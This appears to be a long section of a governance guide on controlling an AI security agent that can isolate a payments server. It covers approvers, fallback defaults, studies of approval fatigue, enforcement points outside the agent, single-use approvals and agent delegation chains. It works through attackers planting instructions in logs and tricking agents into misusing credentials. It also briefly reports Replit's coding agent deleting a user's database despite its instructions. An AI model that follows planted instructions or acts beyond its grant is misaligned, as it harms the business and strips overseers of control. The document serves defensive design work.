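Several people could probably have pressed "approve" before 02:21. The analyst's role may include the right to isolate machines, and some paging tools accept a tap from whoever has the on-call phone. The incident lead joined two minutes before the director and knew more about the attack. But the company has given neither the analyst nor the incident lead authority over card payments, so a click from either would have shown only that the software allowed it.

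The director may be unable to read the logs. Approving the isolation requires judging that the attack is probably real and that the outage is acceptable, and different people are good at each judgement. At the payments company, the analyst and the incident lead can vouch for the evidence, while the duty manager or the director accepts the outage.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the expertise to evaluate an AI system's output and gain nothing from approving it. No one at the payments company meets both conditions. The incident lead has the expertise but will take the blame if the ransomware spreads. The duty manager has no reason to approve too easily but an obvious one to refuse. Recording the two judgements separately at least shows which one was wrong.

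A deputy needs the same authority to decide as the person they replace. The operations director has it because the grant of authority names that role, and being next on the rota would not have been enough. *Escalation Decision Matrix (EDM)* is a template in which financial firms that use AI agents define approval authority as well as triggers, routing and response times. JPMorgan Chase likewise lists both delegated authority and escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among its practices for governing agents.

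The company also needs an emergency override. Stopping the agent is easy, since a mistaken stop usually does little harm and the grant lets the incident lead stop it at any time. Isolating the server after the duty manager has refused is harder. The chief operating officer can order it, because the board's policy lets that officer interrupt any service, but may be asleep too. The company could let the incident lead isolate the server if ransomware has reached a second server and no approver has answered. The lead would have to call the chief operating officer at once and justify the decision the next day. Without conditions like these, a busy security team would soon use the override routinely.

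### When nobody answers

Suppose neither approver has replied by 02:27. The time limits in ordinary governance documents are of little use here. *Escalation Matrix*, a template for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot, sets a target of four hours to resolve a critical event and 24 hours for a high-severity one. An attacker could finish encrypting the company's servers in well under four hours.

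The agent could keep calling and take no other action, isolate the server, or contain it more narrowly, for example by blocking its connections to the company's other machines while leaving its connection to the card processor open.

The table gives a rough average cost for each default, leaving out the outage that a real attack would make necessary anyway. As before, the probability that the attack is real is 33%, and a wrong isolation costs $400,000 on an ordinary night and $2,000,000 at month-end. Suppose also that a real attack would do another $3,000,000 of damage before anyone intervened. Isolation would prevent all of that damage, while the narrower containment would prevent 80% of it and cost $40,000 if the alert is false.

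| Default on silence | Ordinary night | Month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $997,000 | $997,000 |
| Isolate the server | $267,000 | $1,336,000 |
| Block internal connections only | $226,000 | $226,000 |

Doing nothing is by far the worst choice on an ordinary night, but at month-end it costs less than isolating the server. The narrower containment is the best choice on both nights, though the ordinary-night result is sensitive to how much damage it prevents. Below about 76%, full isolation would be cheaper.

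It also takes preparation. Microsoft lists its own partial isolation only for desktop versions of Windows, so the company would need to write a firewall rule in advance. Staff would have to test that card payments still work under the rule, because it might cut off an internal database or password server that the payment software needs.

Whichever default the company prefers, the agent does not gain authority because nobody answers. "Isolate if nobody answers within 15 minutes" is permission to act alone after a delay, and someone has to grant it. The invented grant does not include that permission, and its ceiling would rule out isolating alone here because no second tool has confirmed encryption, so the agent must keep calling. If the company wants either of the other defaults, the chief operating officer and the head of payments have to sign a new grant that includes it.

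Attackers can also exploit the default. If the agent does nothing when no approver responds, they can strike when nobody is awake, as the XorDDoS attackers did to Darktrace's customer. If the default is isolation, someone who wants to stop card payments can plant false evidence and then keep the approvers' phones busy for 15 minutes. The narrower containment limits the damage in both cases. That may be a better reason to choose it than its $41,000 advantage, which was calculated from invented numbers.

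### Stop work authority at Colonial Pipeline

When Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note in May 2021, every employee already had the power to stop work, so the company did not need a default for when an approver didn't respond. Blount, its chief executive, testified that employees had this "stop work authority" if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk. The operations supervisor who ordered the shutdown did not need his approval. In an NPR interview republished by GBH (2021), Blount said that an employee who identifies a risk must contain it immediately.

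The speed of the supervisor's decision is less certain. Blount told NPR that the decision was immediate, but his testimony gives no time for the order. Employees may have spent much of the hour before the shutdown preparing to close the pipeline safely, or the order may have come late. The accounts also differ on where the note appeared. In the testimony, an employee found it on the IT network, while in the NPR interview it appeared on a screen in the control room. *Darkside Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2025), a case study for the US government-backed programme CyOTE, follows Blount in placing the employee who found the note in the control centre.

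At the time, nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Blount told Congress that even a "one percent chance" of a criminal taking over the pipeline's controls justified closing it. Under the threshold rule, acting at 1% makes sense only if a hijacked pipeline would be about 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary shutdown. Blount was defending a decision already made and probably didn't mean the figure literally. Still, that ratio is not absurd for a pipeline carrying 100 million gallons of fuel a day, though it would be for the payments server, where a needless outage and a spreading attack would have costs of the same order of magnitude.

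Colonial left its other decisions to fewer people. Blount himself decided to pay the ransom. Before the company restarted the whole system, its staff scanned for malware and drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line. A company can therefore let many people stop a service while allowing very few to restart it.

Stop-work authority suits an agent less well than a person, because an agent has no job to lose and reads logs that attackers can write to. The payments company could reasonably give this authority to its incident lead and withhold it from the agent.

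### Whether approvers notice a bad request

All of this depends on the approver noticing when the agent is wrong. The evidence on whether approvers do is discouraging, though little of it comes from security teams.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people responded to these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

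Anthropic published these results to explain why the automated check was becoming the default, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure shows little on its own because most commands are harmless. The test is more informative because everyone saw a command they should have refused.

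If the payments approver were as inattentive as these testers, asking for approval would cost more than it saved. Catching 13.6% of wrong isolations would save about $36,000 per alert on average, while a ten-minute wait would cost about $66,000. The testers are a better comparison for an analyst who approves laptop isolations all day than for the duty manager, who may get such a call twice a year and will have to explain the outage in the morning.

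People did better in two smaller experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes one in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% agreed to a harmless call to confirm a flight.

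In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Bad requests were common in both experiments, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. That may explain much of the difference in results, and a security team's real work is more like Anthropic's test.

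Expertise and practice may help less than one would hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that experts as well as novices became complacent, and that simple practice did not cure it. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, as they do in most security teams. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with trained pathology experts, participants abandoned correct judgements after faulty AI advice about 7% of the time, and relied on the AI more under time pressure.

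The most detailed evidence on security analysts comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study at a large university. Experienced analysts used an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not change anything. Across 108 tickets, six analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text on 91%, but its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. They did not approve everything the assistant proposed, and on 34 tickets they filed the report without its proposed action, often because they had information it lacked. For example, the assistant classed one kind of alert as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students routinely set up the connections that triggered it.

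Nobody independently checked whether the analysts or the assistant was right, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. They often removed a recommended action but never added or strengthened one. They may have been correcting an overcautious assistant, or they may have been inclined to close tickets.

Direct tests of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, in security analysts are hard to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there are few empirical studies of what leads analysts to escalate. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports a simulated triage experiment in which the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed analysts towards either over-reliance or scepticism. A company could therefore unintentionally change its approvers' decisions by rewording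 a message.

### The case for approving everything

Security practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on AI as a bigger worry than its invented facts, and largely insisted on keeping a person in the loop. They have a good argument, since an agent that asks before every action cannot turn a planted log entry into an outage unless a person is also fooled, and the company always knows who decided. Yan's results also support asking about everything. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% for participants whose prompts a model had screened first. That gap is small, and the day in Yan's study was too short to tire anyone.

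*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of security teams cannot keep pace. If an agent proposes even one action per alert, a person who spends 30 seconds on each will need 25 hours to review a day's requests. People under that pressure stop reading the requests, a habit that Anthropic and others call approval fatigue, or they turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

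Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue could do. In the simulation, a reviewer's reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *K*)),

where *K* is the number of reviews the person can handle before tiring. With *K* at 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one until reliability reaches 20%. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult agent actions. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of them let through only 42%.

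The result follows almost entirely from the assumed fatigue curve, and no person took part, so the percentages are not evidence about real reviewers. An intruder could plausibly set off dozens of harmless alerts and hide a damaging request behind them. In the model, a damaging request that came after 50 harmless actions got through 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review.

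The objection is strong for laptops and log searches but weak for the payments server, where requests are rare and mistakes are expensive. The company gains little by asking the duty manager about anything else, and each extra request makes the manager less likely to read the important one.

### Fewer requests, better evidence and rechecking

Reducing the number of approval prompts may be necessary, but it does not by itself make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, model screening cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and participants still saw all seven unrequested actions. They approved 46.1% of those actions, slightly more than participants who saw every prompt.

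A third group first wrote rules on whether the agent could read private data, spend, send or delete without asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Some of that increase arose because people who chose "never" did not see the prompts they would probably have refused. But this group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall. Yan added some of its participants after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Even so, a company should not assume that writing a policy will make its approvers stricter.

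What people are asked to approve may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual commands. A person can judge a plan against what they want, which is hard to do with a line of code, though plans may also deserve more objections. The duty manager would likewise decide better if asked to approve "stop card payments until we know more" than if given the name of a machine and a command.

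Hossain and colleagues tested this idea more directly. Adding the exact details of the proposed action cut approvals of bad requests from 55.0% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced them to 32.5%, and arranging the same facts around the consequence of the action reduced them to 24.2%. This last reduction is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the conventional one, but another 17 seconds is a small delay at 02:21.

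The approver must be able to check the evidence too. Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study barely used the assistant until it attached screenshots from the original security tools, even though its earlier text was correct. A language model can invent a tool's findings in text, but in their system it could not produce the screenshots. For the payments server, the endpoint software should supply the alert directly, with the agent's summary alongside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the action is reversible, which for isolation means stating that the server can be reconnected but sales lost in the meantime cannot be recovered.

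Refusing should be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. If the duty manager can approve an outage with one tap but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the company has made approval more likely.

Rechecking a sample of past approvals shows whether the approval process is working. If 5% of approved laptop isolations were wrong, a reviewer who rechecked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60). At an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, so finding no mistakes is only modest reassurance. The sample should also include refusals, since a wrongly refused isolation leaves an attacker on the network. Ideally, the reviewer would not see the original decision,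 because knowing it makes agreement more likely.

Sampling is of little use for the payments server, which may produce only two requests a year. The company can instead use Anthropic's method of planting requests that approvers should refuse. It might page the duty manager on an ordinary night with a realistic false alarm, in which the analyst's notes show that a backup job explains the renamed files. Staff would have to block the real command during the exercise so that a mistaken approval does no harm. The company would learn how long the manager takes to answer, whether the deputy's phone works, and whether either of them reads past the first line of the request.

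## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

The operations director's approval at 02:21 limits the agent only if something outside the agent checks for it before the server goes offline. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstands the grant or follows instructions an attacker planted in a log can isolate the server without asking anyone. The payments company therefore has to turn its written grant into a rule that software applies to every command the agent sends.

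### From a written grant to a rule

The pseudocode below shows how the software applies the grant for the payments server. The software allows each command, refuses it or asks an approver.

```
decide(agent, workflow, action, target, evidence, actions_taken, approval):

    if no grant covers this agent, workflow, action and target: REFUSE
    if someone has suspended the grant: REFUSE

    level = the grant's current level for this action, up to its ceiling
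    if the grant has expired and level is above L2: level = L2
    if level is L0 or L1: REFUSE

    if action is "isolate" and level is L3:
        unless evidence shows a second detection, no payment batch
               and no month-end, and actions_taken shows fewer than
               5 isolations in the past hour:
            level = L2

    if level is L2:
        if there is no approval: ASK
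        unless the right person approved this exact command
               and the approval is still current: REFUSE

    ALLOW
```

The first safeguard blocks any action that no grant covers. If the agent tries to disable the payment software's account instead of isolating the server, the company needs no specific rule to stop it, because no grant covers that action.

Isolation is now at L2, so the software skips the block of conditions and checks for an approval. The block applies only if the security chief later raises isolation to L3. Because it is there from the start, the chief can change the level without removing the conditions that the chief operating officer and the head of payments agreed on. The limit of five isolations is the company-wide cap on all its agents. It is not in the grant, but the software still has to apply it.

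Turning a written grant into code means making its vague terms exact. Suppose the company is in New York and the programmer uses UTC, the standard time on many servers. The month-end ban on the agent isolating systems on its own would then lift at 7 or 8 p.m. on the last day of the month, four or five hours early. The programmer also has to know which system reports a payment batch and how recent the second detection must be. The head of payments should answer the question about batches, since a programmer who guesses is in effect rewriting the grant.

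*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that organisations write agents' permissions as code, an approach known as policy-as-code. An organisation can then audit the rules, keep every version and verify them mathematically before using them. The framework is an untested proposal from three researchers at Google DeepMind.

The payments rule is small enough to verify by testing every case. A second detection and a payment batch can each be present, absent or unknown, while month-end and the cap on isolations each have two values. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. At L3, the agent should be able to isolate the server without approval in exactly one of them. A program can check all 36 in a moment, and the head of payments can read the result without knowing any code.

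A rule that matches what the company wanted can still fail if its inputs are false. The agent may propose an action and a target, but every other input must come from another source. The payment system should report whether a batch is running, the paging system should supply the approval, and a log that the agent cannot edit should supply the number of isolations. If the agent could report "no batch running" itself, it could pass that check even while a batch was running.

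### Where the check belongs

Engineers usually divide the work between two components. The decision point applies the rule to the facts. The enforcement point holds the agent's command, sends a request to the decision point, and passes the command on or blocks it based on the result. Both can run in the same program, but the agent must not control either.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes this arrangement for groups of agents that share work. The enforcement point intercepts a request and identifies the agent that sent it. The decision point then checks the request against the authority the agent received, the current security state and the organisation's policy. The agent's own statements about its authority or condition don't count as evidence. The decision point always gives the same answer for the same inputs and policy version, which makes it far easier to test than a language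 model.

The payments company can also put the rule in the agent's instructions to reduce bad requests, but instructions alone did not stop Replit's coding agent from deleting Jason Lemkin's database.

The enforcement point works only if every route to isolation passes through it. The company should remove the Machine.Isolate permission from the agent's account and give it to the enforcement point, so that the agent and the approver again form a minimal sufficient set and neither can isolate the server alone. If the enforcement point crashes at 02:10, no agent can isolate anything, so analysts need a separate way to isolate machines by hand.

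OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce payment thresholds, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. A check when the agent chooses a tool comes too early, because the command may then wait in a queue, pass through other software or change before it takes effect.

What a permission check can guarantee depends on how close it is to the action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) compares several arrangements. If the software checks a request only when the agent submits it, the facts can change before the action is carried out. A second check immediately before the call to an outside system shortens the time in which this can happen but does not eliminate it. To eliminate it, the receiving system has to check that the authorisation is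 still current as part of making the change.

The payments company can put its enforcement point immediately before Defender, but it probably can't make Defender itself check whether a payment batch is running. If Defender accepts the command and takes two minutes to reach the server, a batch could start in that time and Defender would still isolate the server. The risk is much smaller than if the check had run ten minutes earlier, but the company should not claim that its control prevents every such case.

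The rule must also cover missing facts. Khan and Syed would deny a request by default if a required security record is missing, too old or impossible to verify. This is sensible when an agent is trying to write to a database, but less obviously safe when it is trying to stop ransomware, because refusing also does harm. The pseudocode therefore treats an unknown payment batch as a reason to ask a person. It still refuses when it can't confirm that an approval is real, since otherwise an attacker could get past the approver by breaking the paging system.

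### Tying an approval to one command

When the operations director taps "approve", the software has to record exactly what the director approved. A record that contains only "approved" and a ticket number is dangerous because the agent could use it for a different server or a different action.

Shajari describes a record that names the agent, the action, the target and the other details that matter. It also includes the times between which it is valid. To detect changes, the software puts the details into a standard order and format, then calculates a short code from them with a hash function:

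*d* = Hash(Canonicalize(*m*)),

where *m* is the set of details and *d* is the code, known as a digest. Changing any detail in *m* produces a different digest. Before the action happens, the enforcement point calculates the digest again from the command it has actually received and refuses the command if the two differ. An approval to isolate the payments server therefore won't work for the payroll server, or for releasing the payments server afterwards.

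The digest protects the command from being changed, but it does not check the description the director reads before approving it. If the agent writes "block one suspicious connection" and attaches a command that isolates the whole server, the digest will still match and the director will have approved an outage by mistake. The enforcement point should therefore write the description itself, using the command and a fixed list of what each server does for the business.

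An approval should also expire and work only once. Suppose the director approves isolation at 02:21, the analysts find that the alert was false, and the duty manager brings the server back online at 02:40. The agent may look at the same renamed files at 02:41 and decide to isolate the server again. If the first approval is still valid, card payments stop for a second time without anyone approving the second isolation.

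The right lifetime for an approval depends on how fast the facts change. Ten minutes would be reasonable for the payments server, since the command should take only seconds and the director's knowledge of payment batches soon goes out of date. A lifetime of 30 seconds would make the agent ask again after every network fault. But no fixed lifetime protects against a batch that starts one minute after the approval.

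### A separate identity for each workflow

The agent that watches the payments server may also handle alerts on office laptops, where its grant lets it isolate up to five machines without asking. If it uses one account for both jobs, the enforcement point can't determine from the account which grant applies and would have to rely on the agent to name the workflow. A log entry written by an attacker might cause the agent to name the wrong one.

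OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from those of the staff they work for. It describes an agent's identity as a combination of its software, the running program, the task, and often the client and session. When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a token for that task. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action.

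The payments company can likewise give the laptop workflow one identity and the payments-server workflow another, even if the same model does both jobs. The enforcement point would then use a credential that the agent cannot alter to determine which grant applies. The company could also shut down the laptop workflow after a bad update and leave the payments server protected. Its logs would show which workflow each command came from.

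The separation must also cover what the agent can reach while it runs. If both workflows run in one program that stores both credentials, a manipulated agent can use the more powerful one. More identities mean more accounts to review, so a company with hundreds of small workflows might reasonably group those with the same approver and similar consequences.

### Passing work to another agent

Security products increasingly divide an investigation among several agents. One might sort alerts, another investigate them, and a third contain the threat. At each handoff, one agent gives the next a task and some authority to complete it.

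Khan and Syed state a rule for such chains. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the sets of actions that each link in the chain allows, then the last agent's authority *D* satisfies

*D* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ *C*₃,

which means that it can include only actions that every link allows. Khan and Syed present this as an established principle, not as their own discovery. An invented chain of three agents shows how it works.

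| Link | Actions the link allows |
|---|---|
| Company to triage agent | Search logs, isolate laptops, disable accounts |
| Triage agent to investigation agent | Search logs, isolate laptops |
| Investigation agent to containment agent | Isolate laptops, isolate the payments server |

Only laptop isolation appears in all three rows, so that is the only action the containment agent may take. The investigation agent tried to pass on authority over the payments server, but it did not have that authority itself. The company allowed the triage agent to disable accounts, but the triage agent did not pass that permission on, so the containment agent can't disable accounts either.

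In Khan and Syed's model, each request depends on one verified chain, and an agent cannot combine permissions from different chains. So even if the containment agent has its own grant for the payments server from a separate workflow, it can't use that grant to carry out the investigation agent's request. Without this restriction, a weak agent could get a powerful one to act for it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with valid credentials into misusing them.

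Tomašev and colleagues also propose controlling which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent can be good at investigating alerts and still be a poor judge of whether another agent is trustworthy. They suggest that an agent may need an outside verifier's approval before it hands over part of its work. The payments company could forbid any agent to pass on authority over the payments server.

The intersection rule limits each agent separately, so the company still needs its overall cap on isolations, and the pseudocode's record of earlier actions has to cover all the company's agents.

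Khan and Syed's own contribution deals with an agent that goes wrong after it has passed on its authority. In their example, a user gives a task to agent A, A passes part of it to B, and B passes part of that to C, which may read from and write to a protected resource. A monitor then reports that A is in a degraded state. C's credentials remain valid and its original authority has not changed, but the example's policy makes write access depend on A's condition, so C can still read but can no longer write.

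The effect can also run the other way. If C reads a malicious file, the policy can restrict B's and A's work in the same branch while their unrelated tasks continue. For the most serious cases, the model has a "jail" mode that limits the agents in that branch to a short list of harmless actions. At the payments company, a triage agent that had read a planted log entry could no longer start an isolation through the containment agent, even if the containment agent had never seen the log.

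The model doesn't cover how to detect that the triage agent has a problem, so it depends on something else to do that. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples and logical arguments but report no experiment, so nobody knows how often it would stop an attack or interrupt useful work. Attackers could also exploit jail mode. If a suspicious log entry is enough to trigger it, an attacker could plant one just before starting the ransomware and disable the company's automatic defence.

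### When the facts change after approval

Shajari cites an example from OWASP, a software security non-profit, of an out-of-date authorisation. A purchasing agent gets permission to buy something, and its user's spending limit then falls. The agent still completes the purchase because it holds the earlier permission. An expiry time would prevent this only if it passed before the purchase.

Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes assurance-conditioned continuous authorisation. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, which Shajari acknowledges as the closest earlier work, whoever delegates the authority sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, the system keeps recalculating how much authority the available evidence supports. Shajari mainly adds an account of how evidence can stop supporting authority even when nothing is wrong with the evidence.

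He separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that moment and ∧ means "and". Suppose the payments agent passed two exercises, both on nights with no payment batch. Those results are still valid when a batch starts, since the agent really did pass. But they no longer apply, because nobody has tested the agent in that situation.

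Each version of the agent's authority has a number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. The number goes up by one whenever that authority changes, whether it shrinks or grows. Every authorisation carries the number that was current when the system issued it, and the enforcement point refuses any command whose authorisation has an old number.

Suppose the security chief has raised isolation to L3, so the agent can act alone when a second tool confirms encryption, no batch is running, and it is not month-end. On an ordinary night, a network fault delays the agent's command by five minutes.

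| Time | Event | Current number |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Two tools report encryption and no batch is running. The decision point approves isolation and attaches the number 7 | 7 |
| 02:14 | A payment batch starts. The exercises no longer apply, and isolation falls from L3 to L2 | 8 |
| 02:15 | The command arrives with the number 7, and the enforcement point refuses it | 8 |
| 02:15 | The decision point applies the rule again and asks the duty manager | 8 |

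Nobody edited a policy or changed the agent during these five minutes. The duty manager may still overrule the refusal and decide that stopping the ransomware is worth interrupting the batch. Waiting for the manager lets a person who knows about the batch make the decision, but if the manager takes three minutes to agree in a real attack, the delay costs $60,000 at the $20,000 a minute assumed earlier.

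This number would not be enough under the current grant. Isolation is at L2, so the agent needs approval to isolate the server. Suppose the duty manager approves it at 02:10 after checking that no batch is running, and the batch starts at 02:14. The agent's authority does not change, because isolation still requires approval, so the number stays at 7. The enforcement point would accept the command at 02:15, although the manager's reason for approving it no longer holds.

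Shajari anticipates this problem and proposes a second, optional number that changes when the facts behind a particular approval change, even if the agent's general authority does not. With that number, the start of the batch would cancel the manager's approval and the agent would have to ask again. The payments company needs this part of the design most, but Shajari's prototype does not include it.

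Too many cancellations could be as harmful as too few. The prototype uses one number for everything an agent may do, so a change to its authority over laptops would also cancel an approval for the payments server. An attack changes many things at once, and if each change cancels the last approval, the agent could keep asking for permission while the encryption spreads. Shajari mentions separate numbers for different tasks or resources as a possible extension. At a minimum, the company should choose a short list of facts that can cancel an approval, such as a payment batch or month-end.

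### The test with simulated trades

Shajari tested his proposal on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. He built the prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source project, and ran six scenarios as automated tests.

In the scenario closest to the payment batch, the market moved from normal conditions to ones in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The agent, its credentials and its evidence stayed the same, but its limit for a single order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost the ability to trade live. When the market returned to normal, so did the agent's authority. The authority number rose with each change, from 1 to 2 and then to 3, so an order authorised before the disruption would not have become valid again afterwards.

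Another scenario tested an out-of-date authorisation. The system approved an action under number 1, the agent's authority then shrank, and the number became 2. When the agent presented the old authorisation, the gateway refused it before contacting the broker. As a control, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, which did not affect the agent's authority. The number stayed the same and the system still accepted the earlier approval.

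Two policies also gave different results from identical evidence after a change in the market. The cautious one reduced the order limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Similarly, the security chief and the head of payments could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about what it may do, so the software can't settle their dispute.

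These tests show that the code behaves as Shajari designed it to in the cases he chose, and he claims no more than that. The broker was simulated and did not check the number itself, so the tests leave open whether an outside system could complete an action after the authorisation had gone out of date. The old authorisation also went straight to the gateway, although such delays usually happen in a queue. The tests also do not show that the system accounts for every fact that matters. If nobody has configured it to recognise that payment batches affect isolation, the number will not change when one starts.

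The calculations are fast. Recalculating an agent's authority took 3.6 microseconds on average, and checking a request to isolate a machine took about half a microsecond. Shajari measured these times in an early security-operations version of the prototype, which he does not offer as evidence that the approach works in security. The times exclude delays from the network, databases and outside systems. Finding out whether a batch is running at 02:10 will take longer than the calculations.

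### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

No rule can anticipate everything, so the grant lets the incident lead stop the agent at any time. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Suppose the incident lead stops the payments agent because it appears to be following planted instructions. The program ends, but a command it has already sent may still be queued on the company's automation server, and a second agent may still be working on a task the first one gave it. If the lead instead revokes the agent's credentials and leaves the program running, the agent can't start anything that needs them, but a script it has already launched may keep running.

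The lead therefore needs to do both, then cancel any waiting commands and check what the other agents are doing. If the enforcement point checks every command at the last moment, suspending the grant will block commands already in the queue, but it can't recall a command that Defender has accepted. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority that contains the problem, then confirming that downstream work has stopped. A separate identity for each workflow makes this easier, because the lead can shut off the payments-server workflow without leaving the company's laptops unprotected.

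Neither operation reverses what the agent has done. If the agent has already isolated the server, card payments stay offline until someone releases it. The Machine.Isolate permission covers both isolation and release, so a responder who removes it from the enforcement point also removes the normal way to restore card payments. The company should give at least one analyst separate access to release the server and test that access in advance.

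Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately invalidate active tokens throughout the chain of agents. This would be much faster than waking the incident lead. But for a defensive agent, a circuit breaker has the same danger as jail mode, because an attacker could trigger it deliberately. It should at least page a person who can take over the agent's work.

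### When the settings drift from the grant

The software may match the grant on the day the company signs it and differ a month later. An engineer might restore Machine.Isolate to the agent's own account during an outage and forget to remove it. The company might replace the payments server with one whose name is not in the rule. The duty manager might change jobs but stay on the list of approvers.

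Suppliers can also cause drift when they update their software, even if the customer changes no settings. OpenAI gives the example of a connector (software that links an agent to another system) that can only read data until an update lets it change data too. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. The first line of the pseudocode does this, provided the update gives the new action its own name rather than adding it to an action the grant already allows.

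Comparing the grant with the settings can catch much of this. Each night, a program could list every account that has Machine.Isolate and report any that the company hasn't approved. It could check the approvers and server names the same way. But this comparison can miss a route that nobody has listed, so the company should also try some commands. The following tests use a spare server with its own copy of the grant.

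| Test command | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Isolate the server with the duty manager's approval | Allow |
| Isolate it with only the on-call analyst's approval | Refuse |
| Isolate it with an approval for another server | Refuse |
| Isolate it a second time with a used approval | Refuse |
| Rent a replacement server | Refuse |
| Call Defender directly with the agent's own credentials | Defender refuses |

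The last test is the most important, because the others can all pass even if the agent can bypass the enforcement point. The company should repeat the tests after every change to the agent, the rule or Defender, and periodically even if nothing seems to have changed.

Settings can also become too strict. If the new operations director is missing from the list of approvers, the software will refuse a valid approval at 02:21 while the ransomware spreads. Unlike excessive access, this error causes complaints, so someone is likely to fix it in a hurry by giving the agent more permission than it needs. OpenAI suggests telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, which makes a narrow correction easier.

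When the grant and the settings differ, the company should not assume that the settings are wrong. The agent may have been isolating a new server safely for months because an engineer saw that the server needed protection. That may be a good reason to extend the grant, but the chief operating officer and the head of payments must make that decision.

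## What products, managed services and enterprises do in practice

Most companies that let software contain attacks will start with the settings of a security product they already own, and few will build their own enforcement point first. Some vendors turn on automatic response by default.

### Automatic response in Microsoft Defender

Defender for Endpoint has two features that can act on a machine without a person's approval. A company that requires approval for one does not necessarily require it for the other.

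Automated investigation in Microsoft Defender examines a machine after an alert and acts on the malicious files it finds. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels. At full automation, Defender acts on malicious files without a person's approval. The three intermediate levels require approval for files in all folders, only in core operating-system folders, or in all folders except temporary ones. At the lowest level, no automated investigation runs.

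By default, companies that signed up on or after 16 August 2020 and have not defined any device groups get full automation, while earlier customers have to approve action on every file. Two companies that have never changed their settings may therefore have given the same software different authority.

If nobody approves a pending action within seven days, Defender treats it as rejected. That may be acceptable for a suspicious file on a spare laptop, but ransomware would have finished long before then. Defender's automation levels also depend on where a file is stored, which is unrelated to what the machine does for the business.

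Microsoft recommends full automation and claims that customers who use it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers using lower levels of automation. Customers chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The figure also covers only successful removals, so it doesn't show how often full automation made mistakes.

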